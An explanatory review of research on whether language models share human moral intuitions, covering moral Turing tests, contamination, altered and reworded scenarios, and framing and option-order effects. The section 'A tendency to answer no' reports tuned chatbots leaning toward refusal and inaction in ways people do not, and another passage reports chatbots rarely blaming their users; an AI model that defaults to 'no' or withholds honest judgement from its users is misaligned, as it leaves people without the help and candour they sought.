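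### Readers who prefer the model's explanations

Other researchers have asked people to judge the models. A computer passes a Turing test if human judges can't tell its answers from a person's, and a moral Turing test applies this test to answers about right and wrong. In one variant, the judges instead say which answer is morally better.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions with 286 American adults. Each read ten pairs of short passages on why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Without knowing this, the readers rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, and agreed with them more, although the researchers had picked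 the best answers from a class of 68 students. The overall preference was modest, at 1.4 on a scale where 10 would mean choosing GPT-4 every time. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written half the passages, and 80% of the readers picked out the computer's passage more than half the time. Most mentioned word choice and length as clues.

In a better-known study, published in 2025, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. Scientific American quoted the paper's claim that models have in some respects reached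 human-level expertise in moral reasoning, but also reported a warning from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to treat such findings with skepticism.

These ratings are evidence about what readers like. Nearly everyone thinks armed robbery is wrong, so if readers prefer one of two passages condemning it, the reason must be how the passages are written or argued. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference to style. Readers' beliefs about the author also matter. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed 153 people answers to moral dilemmas from humans and from two older OpenAI models. The readers agreed more with answers they thought were human, whoever had written them. They may have judged answers more harshly when they thought a machine wrote them, or they may have guessed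 "machine" whenever they disliked an answer. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the preference for AI advice changed depending on whether the researchers disclosed its source.

A good explanation is poor evidence of an intuition, as Haidt's story of the brother and sister showed. Failing the test also shows little, since a model could judge exactly as people do and still be identified by its longer sentences.

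### How much agreement can establish

Most work in the field measures whether models' verdicts match human ones. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. The categories of method overlap because a paper can use several.

| What the paper does | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Tests the model's verdicts | 68 |
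| Compares verdicts with a reference standard, such as human ratings | 52 |
| Asks the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Checks consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Examines how the model weighs morally relevant features | 23 |
| Uses some form of moral Turing test | 7 |

None of the papers investigated whether a model's justification actually produced its verdict. Almost all used scenarios that someone had already reduced to the morally relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model.

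They also object to treating human ratings as the correct answers, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. This is a good objection if the aim is to build a wise adviser. It has less force when the question is whether a model has acquired a human intuition, because the model should then be compared with what people think, even if they are mistaken. Averages are a problem here because too many different respondents can match them.

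A model whose ratings correlate at .95 with people's over hundreds of varied acts isn't answering at random, and it can at least distinguish most good acts from most bad ones. If it couldn't, there would be little reason to look for subtler intuitions. The result also shows that a program with no human body or childhood can reproduce much of the pattern in people's ratings. It doesn't show that text alone was enough, because the GPT-3.5 model in the 2023 study had been tuned and had just been given 16 examples.

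Overall agreement is almost no evidence that a model has any particular intuition, such as the one against killing a person as a means of saving others. Suppose five of the 464 scenarios depended on that intuition, and a model without it rated those five acts three points too leniently but matched the average human ratings perfectly on the rest. Its correlation with the human averages would still be above .99 if those averages were spread out as in the imaginary list.

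## Altered cases and newly written cases

A model can also agree with people because its training text included the test items, a problem AI researchers call contamination. Psychologists publish their scenarios, sometimes with people's average ratings, and developers train language models on a large share of the public web. A high score on contaminated items may show only that the model has memorised them.

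A model can also learn a verdict without seeing the exact wording of the item. People have discussed the trolley problem so often that its name alone may produce a stock answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines a study whose prompt told the model that it knew the trolley problem and then asked whether to pull the lever. The author suspected that this phrasing triggered a default learned in training, so also wrote a version that describes the tracks and the people on them without naming the problem.

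Developers may even have trained a model on the test scenario itself. In one published scenario, an AI system that trades shares has to decide whether to use inside information, and some models refuse however researchers word the story. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) offers two explanations. These models may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise this story and refuse. The researchers wrote new scenarios with no published answer, partly because the old one could not show which explanation was right.

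Researchers can get around contamination by altering a known case or writing a new one. To alter a case, they change a few words so that the moral facts change too, for example by replacing the man on the footbridge with a sack of cement. If the verdict changes with the facts, the model can't simply be repeating the answer to the original. But an altered case can be so strange that it looks like a mistake, and a new case can retell a story that appeared many times in the model's training data in other words.

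### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of the scenarios from the 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues and put them into a common format. They then wrote a second version of each scenario that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. Sometimes they changed only one letter, as when a person who cut off a local elder's beard to "shame" him instead did it to "shave" him.

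The researchers recruited 400 Americans online and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original items or the altered ones on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Centaur each rated both sets ten times. Centaur is a version of the same Llama model, trained further on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. The table gives average ratings for seven of the 30 pairs, with the original first.

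| Original act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "Rightfully" convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner | Its "key" | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbour can get in | An elderly "mosquito" | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
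| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | "Taking" his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection | "Into" the intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

On the original items, every model's ratings correlated with people's at .97 or more, which replicates the 2023 result. On the altered items, the correlations fell to between .46 and .64. People changed their ratings a good deal, and the models changed theirs much less.

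| Respondent | Average shift, in points | Correlation between own original and altered ratings | Correlation with people on altered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | .54 | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | .99 | .53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | .89 | .46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.18 | .80 | .64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | .83 | .61 |

Centaur's extra training on human responses made almost no difference. The result is less clear for Centaur and Llama than for the two OpenAI models, because Centaur's correlation of .83 and Llama's of .80 did not differ significantly from people's .54 after correction for the number of tests. But when the researchers predicted altered ratings from original ones, separate lines for people and for each of these two models fitted significantly better than a shared line.

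The correlation of .99 for GPT-4o-mini makes the model look more rigid than it was, because the items again mix clearly good and clearly bad acts. The model rated killing rats more than two points less harshly than killing cats, but this difference hardly affects the correlation. Counting changed verdicts is more informative. People's average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini's changed sign in none.

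People were also less sure about the altered items. The average standard deviation of their ratings rose from about 1.6 points to 2.2, and their average rating for 11 altered items was within a point of zero. Most of the changes make an act pointless, harmless or absurd, as when somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten, rather than turning a good act into a bad one. The study therefore mostly tests whether a model stops praising or condemning an act when the reason for doing so is gone. Only a few pairs, such as the one about prisoners, test whether it can reverse its verdict.

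### Why the models' ratings moved so little

Schröder and colleagues predicted this result from the way language models learn. Training teaches a model to continue strings of tokens, so it should generalise to strings that resemble its training text, but not necessarily to cases that resemble each other in meaning. As a precedent, they mention that many language models have treated "good" and "bad" as very similar because the two words appear in similar contexts. They also mention a version of the false-belief task with transparent containers. A character who can see into a container should know what is inside, but models ignored this detail.

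This explanation is incomplete if it means that models respond only to how many words two items share. GPT-4o-mini's rating moved by 2.37 points when "stray cats" became "rats" and by 0.05 when "wrongfully" became "rightfully", although both changes in wording are tiny. Its rating moved further than people's did in two pairs, the one about the wounded combatant and one in which a student copies a classmate's notes about an exam instead of the answer sheet.

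Much smaller models can respond to tiny changes in wording. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Five people who did not know the study's purpose judged which phrase in each pair was better, and the researchers kept 227 pairs on which the judges largely agreed. The study tested 14 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, some of them base models. The models' answers depended on the few tokens that differed and generally favoured the phrase that people had called better.

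A narrower version of the explanation fits both studies better. "Mocking" is bad in nearly every story, so a model can judge the crying-child case correctly from the usual moral connotation of that one word. The altered scenarios often require more. "Rightfully" is an approving word, and campaigning for prisoners usually sounds admirable, but most people disapprove of the combination. A model that only adds up the connotations of the words will miss this. Even this explanation doesn't cover every case, since few people write fondly of mosquitoes and GPT-4o-mini still condemned shutting one out of an elevator.

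The model may have treated the word "mosquito" as a typing error. Chatbots often receive messages with typing errors, and guessing what the user meant is usually helpful. Schröder and colleagues anticipated this problem and told both people and models that some items would contain surprising words that were not errors. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because models can fail to follow instructions.

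Some of the human participants may have misread items too. Their average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection was 1.76, which suggests that many of them read "into" as "across" or imagined a good reason for doing it. The researchers could have checked for misreading by asking each respondent who was left outside the elevator, but they report no such check. If a model answered "a mosquito" and still gave −3.28, its judgement would be at fault, whereas if it answered "a neighbour", it would have misread the sentence and its rating would be no evidence about its moral dispositions.

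Following the 2023 study, the researchers also showed the models some example scenarios with ratings before the test items, while people in the human survey saw only the instructions. If the examples were ordinary acts with clear verdicts, they may have led the models to treat the next item as ordinary too. The researchers used only this prompt, so the effect of the examples is unknown.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examined how much the choice of model, settings and prompt affects attempts to simulate survey respondents. He repeated part of a published study with 66 defensible combinations of these choices. The correlation between the simulated pattern of answers and the human one ranged from .23 to .84. His material was not about morality, but the range is a reason not to treat a result from one prompt as a fixed property of a model.

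The models are also old. GPT-4o-mini, which the paper's tables sometimes call "GPT-4", is a small model from 2024. Llama 3.1's ratings shifted almost three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's, so the problem clearly varies between models, and newer ones may have overcome it. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 30 pairs on models from 2026. The closest is the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, which included rewritten scenarios, but its overall correlations can't show what happened on particular items where the moral facts had changed. A rerun would now need new pairs to avoid contamination, because Schröder and colleagues printed all 30 altered items in their paper with people's average ratings.

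In the study, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people at .99 on the original items but barely responded to changes that reversed people's verdicts. Whatever newer models do, this result shows that a model can agree almost perfectly with people on published cases and still respond very differently from them when those cases are changed.

### New cases with the relevant facts buried

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, first tried published cases, then wrote new ones. They thought contamination was only part of the problem with standard test items. Whoever writes a typical item has already removed the irrelevant details, chosen words such as "steal" and "lie" that show what is at stake, and ended by asking for a verdict.

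The researchers therefore asked for more than a verdict. Each respondent had five tasks:

- to identify the morally relevant features of the case
- to say how important each one was
- to explain why it mattered
- to reach an overall judgement
- to say what further information would help

Other people then compared pairs of answers, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better one on each of the five dimensions.

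In the first experiment, 22 members of the public and six models answered 12 cases from published collections, and 590 people compared the answers. No model did significantly worse than the public on any dimension, and four of the six did better at identifying relevant features.

For the second experiment, the researchers picked 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351. They had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language and hide the relevant features among irrelevant ones, and an expert in moral philosophy then chose the best 12. Professional philosophers and new members of the public also answered these cases, and 586 people compared the answers. The researchers scored each model on a logarithmic scale. The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to a member of the public's.

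| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at weighing the features of the new cases. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at identifying what further information would help. The models' main weakness was in finding the relevant facts. Kilov and colleagues still call this a "striking reversal" in the version published in July 2026.

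The numbers are less striking than the phrase, since even Claude, which did worst, would win about four comparisons in ten. The new cases were also unfamiliar, lacked the loaded vocabulary of the published ones and contained clutter, so the experiment can't show which of these differences accounted for the result. The assessors had changed too, from mostly North American to mostly British.

The comparison also favoured the human side, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used only the first answer from each model. They did this because they had found that a model's repeated answers were much alike. The philosophers did no better than the public on any dimension, which is perhaps the most worrying result for the method. Philosophical training may not help with everyday cases, or the assessors may not have been able to recognise a better analysis.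 The effect of style reported in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* is a reason to doubt the assessors' judgement.

One of the researchers, the philosopher Seth Lazar, has since raised similar doubts. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he calls the experiment a "baby eval" with too few cases and says that length and style often sway human raters. He now thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person.

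### A larger test with newer models

Lazar and much the same team followed up with a test that needs no human assessors. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 write thousands of cases and kept 1,000, covering different moral concerns in settings from family life to public institutions. Eight models from 2026 listed the morally relevant features of each case. They then repeated the task with a distraction, either irrelevant detail in the case, an emotional story before it or an unrelated chat.

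To compare the lists, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts a text into a long series of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two lists that match perfectly have a similarity of 1. Lists of features from unrelated cases had an average similarity of between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while lists from the plain and distracting versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. The researchers also tried a model with only half a billion parameters, and in several conditions its lists were no more alike than lists from unrelated cases.

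This is good evidence that clutter no longer greatly impairs the best models. The researchers acknowledge that a model could also score well by listing the same vague features every time. A measure of similar meaning may also miss important moral differences. In a separate study, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used the same kind of measure, warned that it is not sensitive to normative concepts, and supplemented it with a language model as a judge.

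The new cases were also easier in one respect. The researchers scored each case with a dictionary of morally charged words and favoured those with the strongest scores, because they wanted clear examples. The 12 cases from 2025 had been stripped of such words. The follow-up therefore suggests that irrelevant detail does little to hinder current models, but it doesn't show whether they can find what matters when the language is neutral. The altered scenarios exposed the same gap, since a model could misjudge them by relying on morally charged words.

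### Better scores from a different task

Zhu and Lazar were responding to another pessimistic result. For an earlier benchmark, philosophers had written detailed criteria for marking analyses of hundreds of moral dilemmas, such as whether an analysis mentioned a particular harm. Analyses by strong models met only about 60 to 75% of the criteria. But nobody had asked a philosopher to write an analysis under the same conditions, so there was no way to tell whether 70% was a poor score.

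Zhu and Lazar instead gave the models the philosophers' task of writing marking criteria, using a sample of 100 dilemmas. An automated judge then checked how many of the philosophers' points the models' criteria included. Gemini 2.5 Pro's criteria covered 83.6% of these points, GPT-5.4's 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's 89.0%, whereas the same models' written analyses had covered only 68 to 72%. Evidently the models could produce many considerations that they left out of an ordinary answer, just as a person giving advice might leave some out.

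They also raised considerations that the philosophers had not. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, points found only in a model's criteria outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the problem, such as giving actionable steps or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. These are not moral considerations in the usual sense, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers would not count them.

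The last part of their argument concerns the philosophers' criteria. The benchmark's instructions required each criterion to describe something most good answers would include, but many criteria were more specific. GPT-5.4 identified and rewrote those that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the rewrites. After 44% of the criteria changed, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

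More general criteria are easier to meet, so some increase was bound to follow. The models that rewrote and checked the criteria were also among those tested. The results for small models raise another doubt. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters wrote criteria that covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, though its analyses covered only 54.4%. Either small models know nearly as much about moral considerations as the best ones, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or a long list of standard considerations will match most of what anybody writes. If the second is right, 89% is less impressive than it sounds. Having a second group of philosophers write criteria for the same dilemmas would show how much of one expert's list another's normally covers.

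The form of the answer also mattered in a different kind of test. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories, gave models either the premises or the conclusion, and asked for the rest. Models lost points for missing a claim and for adding wrong ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51.

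The researchers then found that models were losing points for listing too many claims, or for splitting one claim into two correct halves. When they told five newer models how the scoring worked and how many premises to find, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58. On questions about premises, telling Claude Opus 4.5 only the number of premises raised its score from 0.51 to 0.66. The original scores therefore understated what the models could do, but much of the shortfall remained. Without human scores for comparison, nobody knows how much of the remaining shortfall reflects a weakness in the models.

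The same experiment also shows how contamination can raise a score. When the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, most models did about as well as before, and some did better. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models already knew these arguments from training. The test's use of famous material therefore made the models look better than they were, even though its scoring had underrated them.

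### Being good at ethics and judging as people do

Schröder and colleagues asked whether models judge as people do, while Kilov, Zhu, Lazar and their colleagues asked whether models reason well about moral cases. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, a position paper by Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), defines two tasks that differ in much the same way. One is to predict how a population's judgements about a question will be distributed. The other is to derive a judgement from the principles of a moral theory, with a valid justification. A model could succeed at either task and fail at the other, since the population may disagree with the theory.

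The case of the man in the wheelchair shows how skill can differ from likeness to people. Helping him into a busy intersection sounds dangerous, and a careful reader would probably condemn it or ask for more information, but people rated it 1.76 on average. A model that gave the same rating would match the human average exactly, perhaps by reproducing people's misreading, while a model that gave −3 would look less human and more skilful.

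Zhu and Lazar's results give little direct support to the claim that models have acquired human moral intuitions, because that claim is about how closely models resemble people. People often can't list the considerations behind an intuition. A model that names more considerations than a philosopher may weigh them quite differently from ordinary people, or may still give the verdict that usually accompanies the words in the story.

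Moral skill is still relevant to the question, because a model can't respond as people do to a feature it fails to notice. If current models still missed morally relevant facts whenever a story contained some irrelevant details, they could hardly have a human sensitivity profile for realistic cases. The 2026 results remove much of that worry, but they don't show that noticing a fact changes a model's verdict in the same direction or by the same amount as it changes people's.

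## Rewordings that leave the moral facts unchanged

When Schröder and colleagues changed the moral facts of a case by altering a word or two, the models' ratings often barely changed. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its verdict when the facts are the same. A meaning-preserving rewording tests for this by changing the words, viewpoint or format of the question while keeping the morally relevant facts the same. People often fail such tests, even though a settled moral intuition might be expected to keep their verdicts consistent.

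### How far people's own verdicts shift

The best-known demonstration is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked students to imagine that a disease would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between a safe programme and a gamble. One group read that the safe programme would save 200 people, while the gamble had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the safe programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the safe programme, while the gamble had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the safe programme, although the numbers were the same. Even these two versions may not be fully equivalent, since a reader who took "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200" had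 a reason to answer them differently.

Expertise doesn't seem to reduce these effects. In 2015 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and trolley cases in different orders. Wording and order affected the philosophers' answers about as much as those of other academics. The effects were no smaller when philosophers had to pause and consider other ways of describing the case, or when they claimed expertise on the issue.

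These effects are real but usually modest. McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled well over a hundred experiments that described the same outcomes in positive or negative terms. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. An effect of 0.22 means that about 56% of the time, someone who reads the positive wording gives a more favourable judgement than someone who reads the negative wording, compared with 50% if wording had no effect.

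A model whose verdicts never moved would therefore be steadier than people are, which would neither show that it had a human intuition nor rule one out. Some framing effects may be lapses of performance (what a system produces on a given occasion) rather than of competence (what it knows or can do), and a program with better attention could avoid them. A shift that people do not make is stronger evidence against a human intuition, because it means that something people ignore is affecting the verdict. The most informative result would be a model whose verdicts shift where people's do and nowhere else. The disease problem is a poor test of this because many textbooks print the two percentages.

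When a model's verdict changes after a rewording, the cause may be noise, a framing effect that people share, or a sensitivity that only models have. A tester can measure noise by asking the same question repeatedly. To tell the other two apart, the tester also has to give both wordings to people, which few studies do.

### Rewriting posts from an online forum

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from early 2025. They asked four models who was at fault, and each model could answer the narrator, the other party, everybody, nobody, or that it could not tell.

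Another model then rewrote the posts. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as a remark about the weather. Viewpoint edits either told the story in the third person, about "the main person", or kept the first person but dropped the forum's wording. The table shows how often a model's verdict on a rewritten post differed from its most common verdict in three runs of the original. It also shows the noise floor, which is how often those three runs disagreed with each other.

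| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Viewpoint edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

The surface edits probably had a small effect, most clearly on GPT-4.1. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% as noise, which is nearly right, but their noise floor is a little too high for this comparison because three runs disagree among themselves more often than a fourth run departs from their majority. If each run has a 10% chance of giving a minority verdict, three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a fourth will depart from their majority only about 12% of the time.

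The viewpoint edits had a much larger effect, though viewpoint may not be the main reason. The posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite hardly changed the viewpoint. In one example, it only replaced the forum's acronym "AITA" with "Am I at fault". Yet the first-person rewrites changed 21.3% of verdicts, while the third-person rewrites changed 27.3%. Most of the effect seems to appear once a post no longer follows the forum's style. A model that has read many such posts may have learned how the forum usually answers, and the acronym may prompt it to answer the same way. The researchers also adapted the instructions to each format, which may have contributed.

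The researchers didn't ask people to judge the rewritten posts, so the study can't show whether the 24.3% is a human-like effect. Readers may well judge a man differently when he tells his own story than when somebody else tells it. The researchers checked 100 rewrites and found the central conflict intact in all of them, but they accept that a change of viewpoint can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems or how close the people are. Some of the rewordings may therefore have changed the moral facts a little.

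Verdicts changed mostly in cases where a model was already undecided. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most easily, and verdicts against the other party were the most stable. In one post, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious after caffeine had questioned her request for a cup of Earl Grey. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three models blamed him. A person might also find him less sympathetic after this change, and his attitude is arguably new evidence, so the researchers counted such additions separately.

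Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for the verdict. They had the models explain themselves before answering instead of afterwards, or moved the same instructions into the system message, which developers use to set up a chatbot. Across 1,200 original and rewritten posts, verdicts matched across these structured formats in only 67.6% of cases. Changing the format also altered 19.4% of verdicts from models designed to reason at length before answering. When the researchers gave ordinary models the story without instructions, the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models often offered sympathy and practical advice instead.

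The researchers conclude that the format matters more than anything else they varied, but the samples differ. They chose the 1,200 posts so that the four main verdicts were equally common, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. The smaller sample therefore contained more of the unstable cases. This difference is unlikely to explain the drop in blame, which suggests that a chatbot may rarely blame its user unless asked to judge. A forced choice can therefore misrepresent how it treats the same story in conversation.

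### A tendency to answer "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put reworded dilemmas to both people and models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They first tested 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). The participants and models were given 13 moral dilemmas, on matters such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought.

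The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the dilemmas, they recommended doing nothing more often than people did, a stronger form of the well-known human preference for inaction that psychologists call omission bias. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that helps others.

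The other difference depended on wording alone. Suppose somebody is on an important call when their roommate needs help. They could ask "Do I leave the call to help?" or "Do I stay on the call rather than help?" Anyone who thinks they should help has to say yes to the first question and no to the second. The models tended to say no to both. 404 Media reports that in everyday dilemmas based on the same Reddit forum, this kind of rewording moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

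This is good evidence that the models' answers shift in a way that people's barely do. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the researchers repeated the test with 474 new participants and logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The evidence on inaction is less clear, because making the helpful option an omission changes the situation as well as the wording. Someone who thinks acting differs morally from letting things happen need not treat the two situations alike.

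Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each with a proposal such as "They should override the refusal" or "They should not override the refusal". They counted disagreement with a "should not" statement as support for the act. On this count, the four smallest models supported the acts 24% of the time when the statement said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". The gap arose because these models mostly disagreed with either wording, rejecting 76% of the "should" statements and 77% of the "should not" statements.

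Somebody could consistently reject both statements by holding that the act is optional, but human readers found only one response in a sample of 198 that called the act permissible without recommending it. The forced choice between agreeing and disagreeing did exaggerate the problem, because it counted many refusals and hedged answers as support. The commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were mostly steadier, but agreement between models still fell from 73% on the "should" statements to 59% on the "should not" statements.

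A constant lean towards "no" can hide a model's sensitivity profile without destroying it. Suppose a model says no 20 points too often in every case. Its answers to a single form of question will look too strict or too lenient, but if a tester asks both forms and averages the results, the lean cancels out and leaves the effect of the facts. This method needs answers that still vary with the facts, so it can't detect a profile in a model that always says no.

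Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the biases came from. According to Dolan, the chatbot version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments, had neither. The researchers conclude that companies introduced the biases while trying to make chatbots behave well. This fits chatbots' familiar caution, but the comparison covers only one family of models. A base model that answered at random would also show no bias, so the comparison is convincing only if the base model's answers otherwise depended on the dilemma.

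If the explanation is right, the tendency to say no was added by tuning and is little evidence about what models learn from human text. An advocate of the natural-experiment argument could then disregard it, but would also have to stop relying on tuned models for the human-like results, unless there was separate evidence that those results came from the text.

### Labels and the order of options

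Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a model that changed its decisions about whom to kill because the options were called A and B. People sometimes favour the first or last item on a list, but they are unlikely to change such a decision because of the labels. Oh and Demberg were checking a study by Takemoto (2024), *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, in which models decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The scenarios varied the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and status, and whether they were people or pets. Takemoto had found that the models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

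Oh and Demberg changed the labels in the same scenarios from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The preferences of Llama 2, a small model from Meta, almost completely reversed. With the new labels, nearly all its valid answers were "(B)", whatever happened in the scenario.

A respondent who always chooses the same label should appear to have no preferences, but Llama 2 appeared to have some because of a fault in the original scenarios. In pairs that differed in the number of victims, the outcome favouring the larger group was in Case 1 about three-quarters of the time. The same was true of the outcomes favouring pets over humans, the old over the young, and men over women. A respondent who always picked "Case 1" would therefore seem to hold all these preferences, or the opposite ones if they always picked the other case.

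Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt on four models. Besides the labels and order, they varied details such as the punctuation and whether the question asked what was better "for you" or "for autonomous driving". The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of scenarios. The other three did so in between 0% and 1.3%.

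They conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas, which is too strong a conclusion for the largest model. For pairs of scenarios that differed in only one feature, they compared its answers to the original prompt and to two reworded ones. When the rewording swapped the order of the scenarios, at least one of the three answers differed in only 4% of choices between humans and pets, but in 76% of choices between men and women. However, a respondent who doesn't care about the victims' sex has to pick arbitrarily, and three arbitrary picks will include a mismatch 75% of the time. The model seems to have been indifferent to sex and fairly consistent about species. Its answers about species were inconsistent in 54% of cases when the researchers printed "Case 2" above "Case 1", but that odd layout might also confuse some people.

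Nobody tested people on these prompts. However, Oh and Demberg cite earlier research in which models' survey answers shifted in response to typing errors and random letter changes, which are known not to affect people's answers. Such shifts are hard to explain as human-like framing effects.

Newer models are still sensitive to the order of the options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the worse of two violations, such as a physical injury and an act of disloyalty. They covered seven moral values at six levels of severity and showed every pair in both orders. They then tried to derive a ranking of the seven values from each model's choices. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the order changed either the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one.

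A ranking of seven values depends on 21 choices, so a change in one close choice can alter it, and the figure of 26 out of 30 overstates how erratic the models were. But some changes were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders at three of the six levels of severity. The researchers took each model's answer from the probabilities of its first token, before any reasoning, which may have made the choices less stable than in normal use.

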